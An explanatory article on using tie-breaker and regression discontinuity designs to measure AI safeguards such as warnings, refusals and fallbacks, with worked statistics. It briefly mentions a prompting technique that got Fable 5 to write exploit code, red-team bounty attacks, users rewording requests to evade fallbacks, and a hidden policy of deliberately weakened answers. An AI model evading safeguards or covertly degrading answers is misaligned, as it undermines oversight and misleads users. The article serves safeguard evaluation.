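# Tie-breaker designs for measuring safety interventions triggered by a risk score

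## What is a tie-breaker design, and why use one on a safeguard?

A tie-breaker design is an experiment for measuring the effect of a treatment that normally goes to whoever scores high enough. Subjects with clearly high scores always get the treatment, subjects with clearly low scores never do, and a lottery decides for those in between. Education researchers have used the design to study scholarships and remedial classes. Operators of AI services and online platforms could use it to study their safeguards, because many of these are also triggered by a score. A classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) reads a message, a response, a conversation or a user's history and assigns it a risk score, which is a number for how likely harm is. Statisticians would call this score the running variable. When it reaches a set value, the cutoff, the safeguard blocks, warns, delays or switches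 to a weaker model.

A hypothetical chat service shows the user a warning when a conversation's risk score reaches 0.80. The operator wants to know whether the warning makes people less likely to come back with another harmful request within a day. The numbers in this example are also hypothetical, and a tie-breaker experiment on such a warning is a proposal that has no results.

### Why the logs mislead

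Suppose the logs hold 10,000 conversations with a warning, and another harmful request followed in 12% of them, compared with 1% of the conversations without a warning. The warned conversations were riskier to begin with, which is why the warning appeared, so the twelvefold difference doesn't show that the warning made things worse.

Campbell (1969), in *Reforms as Experiments*, an essay on how governments could test their own programmes, distinguishes two versions of this mistake. When a benefit such as a college education goes to the most promising people, it looks better than it is because they would have done well anyway. When a remedy goes to those in most need, it looks worse than it is. For example, people in a job training scheme start with worse prospects than others, so a plain comparison of later unemployment is biased against the training even if it works. A safeguard is a remedy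 in this sense, so its operator should expect the raw comparison to make it look useless or harmful.

The operator probably has better figures on the classifier than on the warning. *Precision* is the share of flagged conversations that are harmful, and *recall* is the share of harmful conversations that the classifier flags. If reviewers judge 7,000 of the 10,000 flagged conversations harmful, precision is 70%. If the service had 14,000 harmful conversations, recall is 50%. Low precision means that many warnings go to people who did nothing wrong, and low recall means that the warning never reaches much of the harm. Both figures compare the score with what is already in the conversation, not with what the user does next, so they would be the same if the operator replaced the warning with an empty box.

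To ask about the warning itself, statisticians use the idea of potential outcomes. Each conversation has two: what the user would do next if the warning appeared, written Y(1), and what the same user would do if it did not, written Y(0). The effect of the warning on that conversation is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody ever observes it, since the warning either appears or doesn't. (The notation also takes for granted that a warning in one conversation leaves all the others alone, which is doubtful when one person holds several.)

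Averages are more tractable. The difference in the logs splits into two parts:

warned average − unwarned average = (effect on the warned) + (gap that would exist with no warnings at all)

If 20% of the warned conversations would have led to another harmful request without the warning, then the warning cut the rate by 8 percentage points, to 12%. But the warned conversations were also 19 points riskier than the unwarned ones to begin with, so the logs show a rate 11 points higher among warned conversations, as if the warning had done harm. The logs don't contain the 20% figure, and they would look the same if the true figure were 12%, meaning the warning did nothing, or 8%, meaning it raised the rate.

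### Randomising every case

A randomised controlled trial supplies the missing figure by randomly deciding whether each subject gets the treatment, whatever the score. If a coin toss determines who sees the warning, the two groups have, on average, the same mix of risk scores and of everything the service never recorded, so they differ in underlying risk only by chance. The trial requires few assumptions beyond the coin toss actually determining who sees the warning. It identifies the average effect over all conversations, meaning the operator could estimate that effect precisely with enough data. It also identifies the effect at any particular score that occurs.

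If warnings are assigned by coin flip, half of the conversations scoring 0.99 go without one, and half of the people making harmless requests, such as for a pasta recipe, get one. The people who have to carry out this assignment tend to resist it, sometimes with the best intentions.

The classic case is the Lanarkshire milk experiment of 1930, which tested whether a daily ration of milk made Scottish schoolchildren grow faster. *Student and the Lanarkshire milk experiment* (Senn, 2022) reviews the design and the critique that William Sealy Gosset published in 1931 under the pen name "Student". Across 67 schools, about 5,000 children were to drink raw milk, 5,000 pasteurised milk, and 10,000 no milk. Schools chose the milk drinkers by ballot or alphabetically, but could swap some of them for other children if the selection seemed to include too many who were well fed or too many who were ill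 nourished.

The swaps ruined the experiment. Gosset suspected that the teachers had unintentionally steered the milk towards the needier children. The children without milk started ahead by about three months' growth in weight and four months' growth in height, and the experiment lasted only four months. He concluded that it had not produced a valid estimate of milk's effect. Owen and Varian (2020), in *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design*, suggest that a tie-breaker experiment might have been a good compromise. The children in clearest need would have received milk, the best fed would have received none, and a lottery would have decided for the rest.

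### Comparing the two sides of the cutoff

A risk score leaves a record, unlike the teachers' sense of who needed milk. In *Waiting for Life to Arrive*, a history of the regression discontinuity design, Cook credits Campbell with seeing that selection does harm only when it is unknown. If the score alone determines who gets the warning, an analyst knows the selection rule completely.

A regression discontinuity design uses this by comparing cases just above a fixed cutoff with cases just below it, with no randomisation. In the chat example, it compares conversations scoring 0.81 with those scoring 0.79, then uses the trend on each side to estimate what happens at 0.80. The classifier can be mediocre. Campbell wrote that the method would work even if the ratings behind a cutoff rested on "nepotism, whimsey, and superstition", so long as the cutoff were sharp. But if staff exempt certain accounts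 from the warning by hand, the score alone no longer determines who gets it. Campbell advised recording such cases separately and leaving them out of the analysis.

*Noise-Induced Randomization in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Eckles, Ignatiadis and colleagues, 2020) sets out the continuity assumption on which the design rests. If nobody got a warning, the rate of further harmful requests would presumably climb with the score, and the design assumes it would climb smoothly through 0.80, without a step. The same has to hold if everybody got a warning. A step in the actual data at 0.80 must then come from the warning. The assumption fails if anything else starts at 0.80. For example, if the service also sends conversations to a human reviewer from that score upwards, the step combines the effects of the warning and the review, and no amount of data will separate them.

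People often describe the design as a small natural experiment because luck determines which side of the line a borderline case lands on. Eckles and colleagues point out that the standard analysis doesn't use that luck. They take data on 11,306 patients in South Africa diagnosed with HIV, where guidelines called for immediate treatment if a count of certain immune cells fell below 350 per microlitre of blood. The standard method, which fits a straight line on each side of the threshold, estimates that immediate treatment increases the share of patients staying in care by 16 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 8 to 25. But blood counts vary from one measurement to the next, and other researchers had measured by how much. Using only that known noise as the source of randomness, Eckles and colleagues estimate an increase of 11 points, with an interval from 1 to 21. Both estimates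 are positive, and the second depends less on the shape of the lines. An operator whose classifier returns the same number every time it reads the same text can't use repeat measurements to estimate noise in this way.

The result can depend on whether researchers fit straight lines or curves to the data. Cook recounts a study of American students who made the Dean's List, an honour for averaging at least 3.5. The researchers fitted straight lines, found a jump in the next term's grades at the cutoff, and concluded that the honour had an effect. Joyce Sween, a student of Campbell's, fitted a curve to the same data and the jump disappeared. The same problem can arise with risk scores, since harm may well rise steeply near the top of the scale.

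Even when everything goes right, the design identifies the warning's effect only at a score of 0.80. All conversations at 0.85 are warned and none at 0.75 are, so neither score has a comparison group.

### Randomising only near the cutoff

The tie-breaker design puts a lottery where the regression discontinuity design has only a line. The operator picks a randomised band around the cutoff, say from 0.70 to 0.90, and tosses a coin for each conversation inside it. The chance that a case receives the safeguard, given its score, is its treatment probability. The operator sets this number in advance, so it is known exactly. For the chat example the three designs give:

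| Risk score | Randomised controlled trial | Regression discontinuity design | Tie-breaker design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.70 to just under 0.80 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Above 0.90 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

Kluger and Owen (2022), in *Kernel regression analysis of tie-breaker designs*, give the general rule. For a cutoff t and a band extending Δ to either side, the treatment probability is 0 for scores below t − Δ, 1/2 from t − Δ to t + Δ, and 1 above t + Δ. Here t is 0.80 and Δ is 0.10. The design becomes a regression discontinuity design when Δ is zero and a randomised controlled trial when the band covers every score.

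Suppose 4,000 conversations fall in the band, and half are randomly assigned a warning. Another harmful request follows 8% of the warned conversations and 12% of the others, so the warning lowered the rate by an estimated 4 percentage points for conversations scoring between 0.70 and 0.90. This is a local effect, the average effect for cases in a stated range of scores. Estimating it requires no assumption about smooth curves, because the comparison within the band is an ordinary randomised trial. The comparison remains valid even if human review also starts at 0.80, because warnings are still random among the conversations that go to review.

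An operator may want the effect at a single score inside the band, such as 0.75. Kluger and Owen show that the design identifies this too, but estimating it again requires assuming some smoothness, because few conversations score exactly 0.75 and the estimate must also use those with nearby scores. They also show that, at the cutoff itself, a regression discontinuity design needs about 2.8 times as many subjects as a design with the lottery to reach the same accuracy.

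Outside the band, the experiment can't measure the warning's effect without a model that extends the trend. Every conversation scoring 0.95 gets a warning, so nobody learns what its user would have done without one. Campbell imagined a study of military service based on recruits near the lowest acceptable test score, and called applying its result to the most able men "hazardous in the extreme". With a safeguard, the most dangerous users may well have the highest scores, and a warning that deters someone at 0.78 may do nothing to someone at 0.98. A smaller problem inside the band is that low scores are probably far more common than high ones on most services, so a band centred on 0.80 will hold more conversations below the cutoff than above it. The average effect therefore gives more weight to milder cases, and the lottery adds more warnings than it removes.

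In return, the operator gets an experiment that still shows the warning in every conversation scoring above 0.90 and in none scoring below 0.70. It assigns the warning at random only between those scores, where the existing rule was already rather arbitrary, since hardly anyone would argue that a conversation scoring 0.81 is more dangerous than one scoring 0.79. Results from this range also help the operator decide where to put the cutoff. If the warning does nothing between 0.80 and 0.90, the operator has a reason to raise the cutoff and interrupt fewer people. If it works just as well at 0.72 as at 0.88, there is a case for lowering the cutoff.

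### Where the design came from

The tie-breaker lottery is older than the regression discontinuity design, which is now better known. Donald Campbell, a psychologist at Northwestern University, invented the regression discontinuity design in 1958, by Cook's account, and published it with Donald Thistlethwaite in 1960 in a paper on the effects of academic awards. Campbell later explained that the design came out of his argument for a tie-breaking experiment on fellowships. In *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, Campbell and Stanley (1963) first described a true experiment that assigned awards at random to applicants at or just below the cutting score, then presented the comparison of regression lines as a substitute. They added that randomized experiments of this kind were feasible and that people should run them.

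Campbell's 1969 essay proposes a lottery among people with tied scores, and it regards everyone in "a narrow band of ability at the cutting point" as tied. Recent papers tend to credit the essay only with a lottery among people whose scores are exactly equal. Li and Owen (2022), in *A general characterization of optimal tie-breaker designs*, describe it that way, as do Kluger and Owen. A classifier that reports its score to several decimal places needs the band, because exact ties would be too rare to make an experiment. Boruch (1975) justified using a band of some width in *Coupling Randomized Experiments and Approximations To Experiments in Social Program Evaluation*. As Kluger and Owen summarize the argument, the score is an imperfect measure, so small differences in it are essentially arbitrary.

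The literature is hard to search partly because researchers kept reinventing both methods under new names. The tie-breaker design, for example, is called a "cutoff design" in clinical trials. Li and Owen list past uses in remedial English for new university students, a programme to keep young people out of delinquency, and college scholarships. None of these used a score from a machine-learning model, though Owen and Varian mention such a model as a possible source.

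## What is randomised, and what is measured, when an AI safeguard is tested?

The warning in the chat example has one score, one cutoff and one action. The safeguards on current AI models have more parts, so an operator testing a safeguard has to decide which part to randomise, for whom, and what to measure afterwards.

### Two safeguards in use

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, screens conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a version built for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its first stage is a probe, a simple formula that reads the numbers the model computes internally as it writes (its activations) and turns them into a score. The model has to compute these numbers anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing and can score every exchange. When the probe's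 score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a more expensive classifier, a fine-tuned language model that reads the request and the answer together. The system then combines the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Both scores are log-odds, so a 50% probability of harm is a score of 0 and a 90% probability is about 2.2. If the final score is above its own cutoff, the system refuses the request. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes a similar arrangement in the later Claude Opus 5, where a probe also checks every request and passes on the ones it flags.

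Anthropic tested the Sonnet 4.5 system in a shadow deployment, scoring real traffic without acting on the scores. Between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, calls the 0.05% a refusal rate on harmless queries, whereas Cunningham and colleagues give it as a share of all traffic. The two descriptions agree only if nearly everything the system flagged was harmless.

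A shadow deployment helps plan an experiment by showing how many cases fall in each range of scores, and so how many a given band would enrol. It can't measure the effect of refusals, because the system refused nobody. Comparing the shadow month with a later month of real refusals wouldn't isolate that effect either, because users, attackers and models all change between months.

The two stages also limit which exchanges the band can include. Only escalated exchanges have a final score, so the part of the band below the final cutoff contains only exchanges that the probe escalated. To include exchanges that the probe would not normally escalate, an operator has to lower the probe's threshold during the experiment and run more second-stage checks.

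When classifiers flag a request to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, a weaker model usually answers instead. Anthropic calls this a fallback. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that fallbacks happened in less than 5% of sessions on average and that the weaker model was Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a help page that also covers Fable 5.1 and 5.2, gives the current rules. Requests about offensive cybersecurity go to Opus 4.8 and those about biology and chemistry go to the newer Opus 5, while attempts to extract the model's reasoning are refused without a fallback. In the apps, the user sees a notice, the reply is labelled with the name of the model that wrote it, and the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back.

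A tie-breaker experiment on either system is a proposal.

### Detection, effect and total harm

Asking whether such a safeguard works may mean asking whether the classifier detects harm, whether the safeguard changes what happens in cases with a given score, or whether the whole system reduces total harm. An incident in June 2026 involved all three questions. Amazon researchers found a prompting technique that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier blocks this technique in over 99% of cases, which is a result about detection. It also reports that less capable models, including some from other companies, could find the same vulnerabilities. This bears on total harm, because blocking users achieves little if they can get the same help elsewhere.

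Neither finding shows what people do after Fable 5 blocks them. They might give up, reword the request or open another company's chatbot. For cases with scores in the band, a tie-breaker experiment could measure how the block changes people's behaviour on the service.

The three questions can have different answers. A warning might deter nearly everyone who sees it while total harm goes up, because the most dangerous users have learned to keep their scores low.

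Attack testing gives little evidence about whether an ordinary user with a borderline request would have given up. Cunningham and colleagues had people try to break their system for an estimated 1,736 hours, in about 198,000 attempts. The testers found one serious hole, defined as an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. That is good evidence that the system is hard to beat, but the testers were working for a bounty, which gave them a strong reason to keep trying that an ordinary user doesn't have.

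Borderline requests are mostly harmless. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to trigger on a "safety margin" of requests that are probably benign, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. In a later post on its cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic says that it can adjust the size of this margin and made it larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. It sorts requests into four groups: prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk uses such as developing exploits, lower-risk uses such as scanning publicly accessible systems, and benign uses such as debugging. The margin overlaps mainly with the lower-risk group.

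A band around Fable 5's cutoff would therefore probably include many people doing ordinary security work and very few criminals. The experiment would produce plenty of data on how the fallback hinders legitimate users, but much less on the harm it prevents.

### Message, conversation or account

The unit of the experiment is whatever gets a single random draw. Drawing separately for every message gives the most data, but it suits these safeguards badly because a user who triggers a fallback can edit the message and try again. Anthropic's help page says that this often helps. If each try has a new 50% chance of avoiding the safeguard, half of the users in the band get past it on the first try, three quarters by the second and seven eighths by the third, even if their edits don't change the score.

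The safeguard also stays in effect after the message that triggered it. In the apps, the rest of the conversation stays on the weaker model. For developers who connect their own software to Claude, Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes "sticky routing", in which later turns can bypass the original model and go straight to the fallback model for about an hour. Those turns are not randomised separately.

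Randomising once per conversation fits this behaviour better, but a user can open a new conversation and be randomised again. A notice in one conversation may also change what the same person types in the next, so it can affect conversations in the untreated arm.

Randomising once per account mostly closes that loophole, although anyone with two accounts still gets two draws, and a business account may cover thousands of people who use that company's product. Some safeguards must be randomised by account. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training the model to be more conservative with users flagged as potentially high risk, and a "safety context" that combines warning signs from several conversations. Because these safeguards apply across a user's conversations, randomising each conversation separately would give the same person a mixture of both arms.

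For a fallback like Fable 5's, a sensible compromise is to score each conversation but draw once per account, so that all of an account's conversations in the band go to the same arm. The price is that conversations from one account resemble each other and carry less information than the same number from different people. If each account contributes m conversations and the outcomes of two conversations from one account have a correlation of ρ, then

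equivalent number of independent conversations = total conversations ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If 1,000 accounts produce 4,000 conversations, and conversations from the same account have a correlation of 0.5, the operator has the equivalent of 1,600 independent conversations. An account enters the experiment the first time it scores in the band. Later triggers are harder to handle because the first intervention can change the account's subsequent scores.

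### What the other arm gets

To define the effect of a block, the operator must specify what happens to people in the comparison arm, who are not blocked. If they receive no intervention, the experiment measures the full effect of adding a block to the remaining defences, such as the model's training to decline dangerous requests. This comparison is the most informative, but it is also the hardest to justify in a field such as biological weapons.

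When a trial compares a block with a fallback, both arms have a safeguard. The result shows whether refusing outright prevents more harm than answering with a weaker model, and how much more it hinders legitimate users. But if harm is equally common in both arms, the operator can't tell whether both safeguards work or neither does.

The difference in lost legitimate use may be large. The testing company Vals AI ran Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the model scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused, and 55.56% when each refusal counted as a failure. These are exam questions, so the whole difference is lost legitimate use. However, a science exam is close to a worst case. Across Vals AI's full set of tests, counting refusals as failures lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

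The simplest of these experiments compares a warning with no warning. The same model answers in both arms, so any difference comes from the warning's effect on the reader.

Some people assigned to a fallback will get a block instead. Users of Anthropic's apps can turn off automatic switching, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation, and developers get no fallback unless they set one up. The operator should still compare the groups as the lottery formed them, which statisticians call intention-to-treat analysis. People who turn switching off probably differ from those who leave it on, so removing them from one arm would bring back the selection problem that the lottery solved.

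### Whether users can see the safeguard

Fable 5 launched with one safeguard that its users could not see. If a request concerned building frontier language models, Fable 5 still answered, but Anthropic limited how useful the answer was. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Critics objected that people could unknowingly get a deliberately weakened answer.

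Anthropic reversed the policy within two days. A changelog entry dated 11 June in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 records that such requests now fall back to an Opus model, as flagged requests on other topics do. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces the company's explanation in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Anthropic said that visible safeguards "can be probed, so they have to be robust", which takes time, whereas invisible ones can be targeted more narrowly and released quickly with few false positives. It called its choice "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

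An invisible safeguard also lets experimenters isolate the effect of the weaker answers, because users who can't tell which arm they are in can't react to the assignment itself. A placebo serves the same purpose in a drug trial. A visible fallback switches users to a weaker model and also tells them that a classifier has flagged them, which may deter some, irritate others and prompt others to reword their requests.

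Even so, an operator that plans to run a visible safeguard should test a visible one. Users' reactions are part of its effect, perhaps the largest part, so a result from a hidden version wouldn't apply to the visible one. Hiding the safeguard would also repeat what Anthropic's critics objected to, since people would rely on weakened answers without knowing they were weakened.

### What to count, and for how long

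The most important outcome is completed harm, which the operator will almost never see. The usual substitute is whether the user obtained help detailed enough to be dangerous. Cunningham and colleagues had language models write criteria for each of their forbidden questions. They counted an answer as harmful if it met at least half as many criteria as an answer from a model without safeguards. That works for eight questions known in advance. In live traffic, graders would face thousands of different requests and would need criteria for each type or a more general scale.

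The outcome should include dangerous help from any of a user's conversations that day. Suppose each arm has 1,000 users. Without the safeguard, 60 users get dangerous help from their first request and nobody else does later. With the safeguard, 10 get it from their first request and 30 more get it after rewording. The safeguard cuts the number from 60 to 10 if only first answers count, but from 60 to 40 over the whole day. The operator should care about the whole-day figure.

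Reworded retries are worth counting separately because they help explain a result like this one, but they are a poor measure of harm. People have no reason to reword a request that was answered, so a safeguard will tend to increase retries even when it works perfectly. Harmless users also retry, and Anthropic encourages them to do so.

Moves to another service are even harder to measure, because the operator sees only that an account has become inactive. The log looks the same for an attacker who gave up, an attacker who went to a competitor and an irritated chemist who cancelled. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions, so at least some of the inactive accounts will belong to legitimate customers. The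 operator can report inactive accounts as a separate outcome but shouldn't count them as harm prevented.

To measure lost legitimate use, graders need to judge whether a request was legitimate and whether the user ended up with what they wanted. They should judge legitimacy only from what the user wrote before the lottery, because what people write afterwards depends on the arm. Someone who has just lost access to the better model may explain their job at length, while someone who got an answer has no reason to.

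All of these results depend on how long the operator tracks each account. Tracking should start when the account first scores in the band and last equally long in both arms. An hour would catch many of the retries, but for software built on Claude, most of that hour would overlap with the sticky routing. A day, as in the chat example, leaves time for a fresh attempt. A month would also catch people who leave, but Anthropic deletes traffic on its most capable models after 30 days in almost all cases, so graders would have to work as the data came in.

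Classifiers are also updated during long experiments, so a score of 0.80 may describe quite different requests in June and September. Three weeks after Fable 5's launch, Anthropic announced the new cybersecurity classifier, which flagged harmless coding requests more often than the old one had. In early August it retrained the biology classifier, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%. By September, according to Axios, some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

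### Assigning the safeguard, step by step

Suppose the operator of the hypothetical chat service replaces its warning with a visible fallback and compares it with no intervention. The operator randomises each account once, observes it for a day, and keeps the risk-score band from 0.70 to 0.90. The procedure would be as follows.

1. Freeze everything that affects the score. In a system like the one for Sonnet 4.5, that means the probe, the second classifier, the weights of 0.55 and 0.45, and both cutoffs. It also means the guarded model itself, because the probe reads that model's activations and could score the same text differently after an update. If an urgent fix can't wait, the operator ends the experiment and starts a new one with the new version.

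2. Compute the score and log it before anything acts on it. A system that keeps scoring while the model writes will produce many scores for one exchange, so the operator has to choose one moment in advance. The simplest is after the user's request and before the first word of the answer. If the score later climbs above 0.90, the fallback happens in both arms, so "nothing" here means nothing unless the score later passes 0.90.

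3. Check the score against the band, after setting aside any accounts with an exemption, such as approved access for defensive security work.

4. Draw a random number that belongs to the account. Software can do this with a hash function, which turns any input into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input. The input here is the account's identifier, the name of the experiment and a secret key, and the output is a number between 0 and 1. The account then keeps its number, an auditor can recompute it, and a user without the key can't predict it. The text of the message has to stay out of the input, or changing a comma would produce a new draw.

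5. Log the treatment probability, which is 0 below the band, 0.5 inside it and 1 above it. The account gets the fallback if its random number is smaller than this probability. If the operator changes the 0.5 partway through and hasn't logged it case by case, later analysts will have to guess how likely each account was to get the fallback.

6. Act, and log what actually happened. This can differ from the assignment. In Anthropic's service for developers, for example, a user gets a plain refusal if the fallback model is overloaded.

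7. Have people who don't know the arm grade the outcomes. Software should first remove the notices and the names of the models. Writing style may still give the arm away, so the operator can ask graders to guess it and check whether they do better than chance. They also shouldn't see the verdict of the classifier that produced the score, because its mistakes would then affect the outcomes as well as the assignment.

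The log for five hypothetical accounts might look like this:

| Account | Score | Treatment probability | Random number | Assigned | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.42 | 0 | 0.29 | Nothing | Nothing |
| B | 0.74 | 0.5 | 0.81 | Nothing | Nothing |
| C | 0.83 | 0.5 | 0.37 | Fallback | Fallback |
| D | 0.88 | 0.5 | 0.12 | Fallback | Refusal (fallback model overloaded) |
| E | 0.95 | 1 | 0.66 | Fallback | Fallback |

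The randomised comparison is between accounts like B and accounts like C and D. D's user got a refusal, but D stays in the fallback arm because overloads may be more common at busy hours, when different people are online. A and E are excluded because they scored outside the band.

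## How much precision does randomising near the cutoff buy?

Comparing accounts like B with accounts like C and D leaves out accounts like A and E, although most accounts on most services will resemble A. A regression can include them if the operator assumes something about how harm changes with the score. Owen and Varian assumed a separate straight line for each arm and calculated how precision depends on the share of cases in the lottery.

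### The two-line model

The calculation replaces the scores of N cases with ranks, spaced evenly from −1 to +1 with the cutoff at 0, so half of the cases lie above it. Safeguards normally act on far less than half of all traffic, so N must count only the cases in some range around the cutoff, with equal numbers on each side. In the chat example, the operator might take the 5,000 conversations just above 0.80 and the 5,000 just below. If the band holds 2,000 from each side, the share of cases randomised, Δ, is 0.4. On the rank scale, the band runs from −Δ to +Δ.

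The model is:

Y = β₀ + β₁x + β₂z + β₃xz + ε

Y is the outcome, here 1 if another harmful request follows within a day and 0 if not. The rank is x, and z is +1 for a warned conversation and −1 for an unwarned one. Everything else that affects the outcome goes into ε, which averages zero, has the same variance σ² at every score and is independent from case to case. The four βs are unknown numbers that the regression estimates. Putting in the two values of z gives the two lines:

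warned: (β₀ + β₂) + (β₁ + β₃)x

unwarned: (β₀ − β₂) + (β₁ − β₃)x

The effect of the warning at rank x is the gap between them, 2(β₂ + β₃x). At the cutoff, x is zero, so the effect there is 2β₂, which is also the average effect over all N cases. If the warning lowers the rate by 4 percentage points at the cutoff, 2β₂ is −0.04. If β₃ is zero, the warning works equally well at every score.

### Why a fixed cutoff is imprecise

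With a fixed cutoff, every case with a positive x has z = +1 and every case with a negative x has z = −1, so the correlation between x and z is 0.87. If harm is more common among the warned conversations, this correlation makes it hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the score and how much from the warning. A regression can still separate the two because scores vary within each arm, but its estimate of the warning's effect is noisy.

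A standard result in regression is that a correlation of ρ between two predictors multiplies the variance of each coefficient by 1/(1 − ρ²). The model's other two terms, the constant and xz, don't change this factor, because their average products with x and z are zero when everything is symmetric around the cutoff.

The correlation depends on the average product of x and z, which Owen and Varian call φ. Inside the band, the lottery makes z = +1 and z = −1 equally likely at every rank, so the products cancel out. Outside it, z has the same sign as x, so the product is just the distance from the cutoff. The average over all cases is therefore:

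φ(Δ) = ∫ x dx, from Δ to 1, = (1 − Δ²)/2

The variance of x is 1/3 and the variance of z is 1, so ρ² = 3φ², and:

variance of the estimate of β₂ = (σ²/N) × 1/(1 − 3φ²)

For a fixed cutoff, φ is 1/2 and the variance is 4σ²/N. For a full randomised trial, φ is 0 and the variance is σ²/N. Dividing the fixed-cutoff variance by the variance at a given Δ gives the efficiency of the tie-breaker design relative to regression discontinuity:

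relative efficiency = 4(1 − 3φ²) = 4 − 3(1 − Δ²)² = 1 + 3Δ²(2 − Δ²)

An efficiency of 2 means that half as many cases give the same precision. The formula applies to the effect at any score because β₃ loses precision in the same way as β₂. Its term, xz, overlaps with the constant by the same amount, φ. But in every design, the variance of the estimated effect is four times as large at either end of the score range as at the cutoff.

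The table applies the formula to the 10,000 conversations, assuming that another harmful request follows about 10% of them, which makes σ² about 0.09. The figures are approximate because the variance of a yes-or-no outcome differs somewhat between scores. The last column uses a rule of thumb from MDRC's *A Practical Guide to Regression Discontinuity*, a manual for evaluators of social programmes, that a study has an 80% chance of detecting a true effect 2.8 times as large as its standard error.

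| Share randomised, Δ | Relative efficiency | Standard error at the cutoff (percentage points) | Smallest effect with an 80% chance of detection (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (regression discontinuity) | 1.00 | 1.20 | 3.4 |
| 0.1 | 1.06 | 1.17 | 3.3 |
| 1/3 | 1.63 | 0.94 | 2.6 |
| 0.4 | 1.88 | 0.87 | 2.4 |
| 1/2 | 2.31 | 0.79 | 2.2 |
| 1 (randomised controlled trial) | 4.00 | 0.60 | 1.7 |

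If the warning lowers the rate by 2 points, the operator has about a 38% chance of detecting the effect with a fixed cutoff and about a 63% chance if it randomises within a band that holds 40% of the cases.

Randomising a tenth of the cases adds only 6% to precision, because the lottery changes the assignment of few cases, and those are so close to the cutoff that they contributed little to the correlation. A share Δ of the cases, at an average distance of Δ/2 from the cutoff, accounts for only Δ²/2 of φ, so φ falls from 0.500 to 0.495. The estimate at the cutoff still depends mainly on distant cases, which determine the slopes of the lines, and all of those are warned on one side and unwarned on the other. Widening the band further keeps increasing precision but also withholds the safeguard from more dangerous cases.

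The operator can also ignore the lines and compare the two arms inside the band. With 4,000 conversations there, the standard error is about 0.95 points, against 0.87 for the two-line model. The 6,000 conversations outside the band add so little precision that the operator may as well avoid assuming straight lines. With only 1,000 conversations in the band, the standard errors are 1.9 and 1.17 points, so the operator has to choose between a noisier estimate and one that relies on the straight-line assumption.

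### Bell-shaped scores

The factor of 4 between a fixed cutoff and a full trial holds for evenly spread scores. Many test scores follow a bell curve instead, and the economist Goldberger had found the corresponding factor for those almost fifty years earlier. His *Selection Bias in Evaluating Treatment Effects* (1972) showed with a simple model of test scores that the bias against remedial programmes disappears if an earlier test score alone decides who gets the programme and the regression includes that score.

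Assigning treatment by score alone gives a less precise estimate of its effect than assigning it at random. When a bell-shaped score is split at its average, its squared correlation with treatment is 2/π, or about 0.64 (for evenly spread scores it is 0.75). The variance of the estimated effect is then 1/(1 − 2/π), or about 2.75, times what random assignment would give, so 100 randomly assigned pupils give as precise an estimate as 275 assigned by score. In a second paper that year, Goldberger found the same factor when the effect of the programme varies with ability, as the two-line model allows.

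The factor is smaller because a bell curve has long tails. Scores vary more within each arm relative to the distance between the arms, so the regression can better separate the effect of the score from the effect of treatment. Randomising cases in the middle therefore adds less precision. Owen and Varian's formula for bell-shaped scores gives a relative efficiency of 1.03 with a tenth of the cases randomised, 1.30 with a third and 1.64 with half.

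An operator can always make scores evenly spread by converting them to ranks, but must then assume that harm rises in a straight line with the rank rather than with the score. Scores near a safeguard's cutoff probably fit neither pattern, since they tend to thin out towards the top. Li and Owen find that for uneven scores like these, other treatment probabilities can do better than 0, 1/2 and 1.

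### If the lines are really curves

The calculation so far has favoured the fixed cutoff by assuming straight lines. Distant cases help to estimate the effect at 0.80 only if the lines really are straight all the way there. If harm rises steeply near the top of the scale, straight lines will give a wrong answer, as they seem to have done with the Dean's List. The usual remedy is to fit curves, but the estimate from a fixed cutoff then becomes very unstable.

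Owen and Varian repeat their calculation with terms in x² and x²z, which give each arm its own curve. The table shows the standard errors, in percentage points, that their formulas give for the same 10,000 conversations. The tie-breaker design randomises 40% of the conversations.

| Design | Straight lines, at the cutoff | Curves, at the cutoff | Straight lines, at the highest score | Curves, at the highest score |
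|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression discontinuity | 1.20 | 1.80 | 2.40 | 12.6 |
| Tie-breaker, Δ = 0.4 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 1.75 | 5.1 |
| Randomised controlled trial | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.20 | 1.8 |

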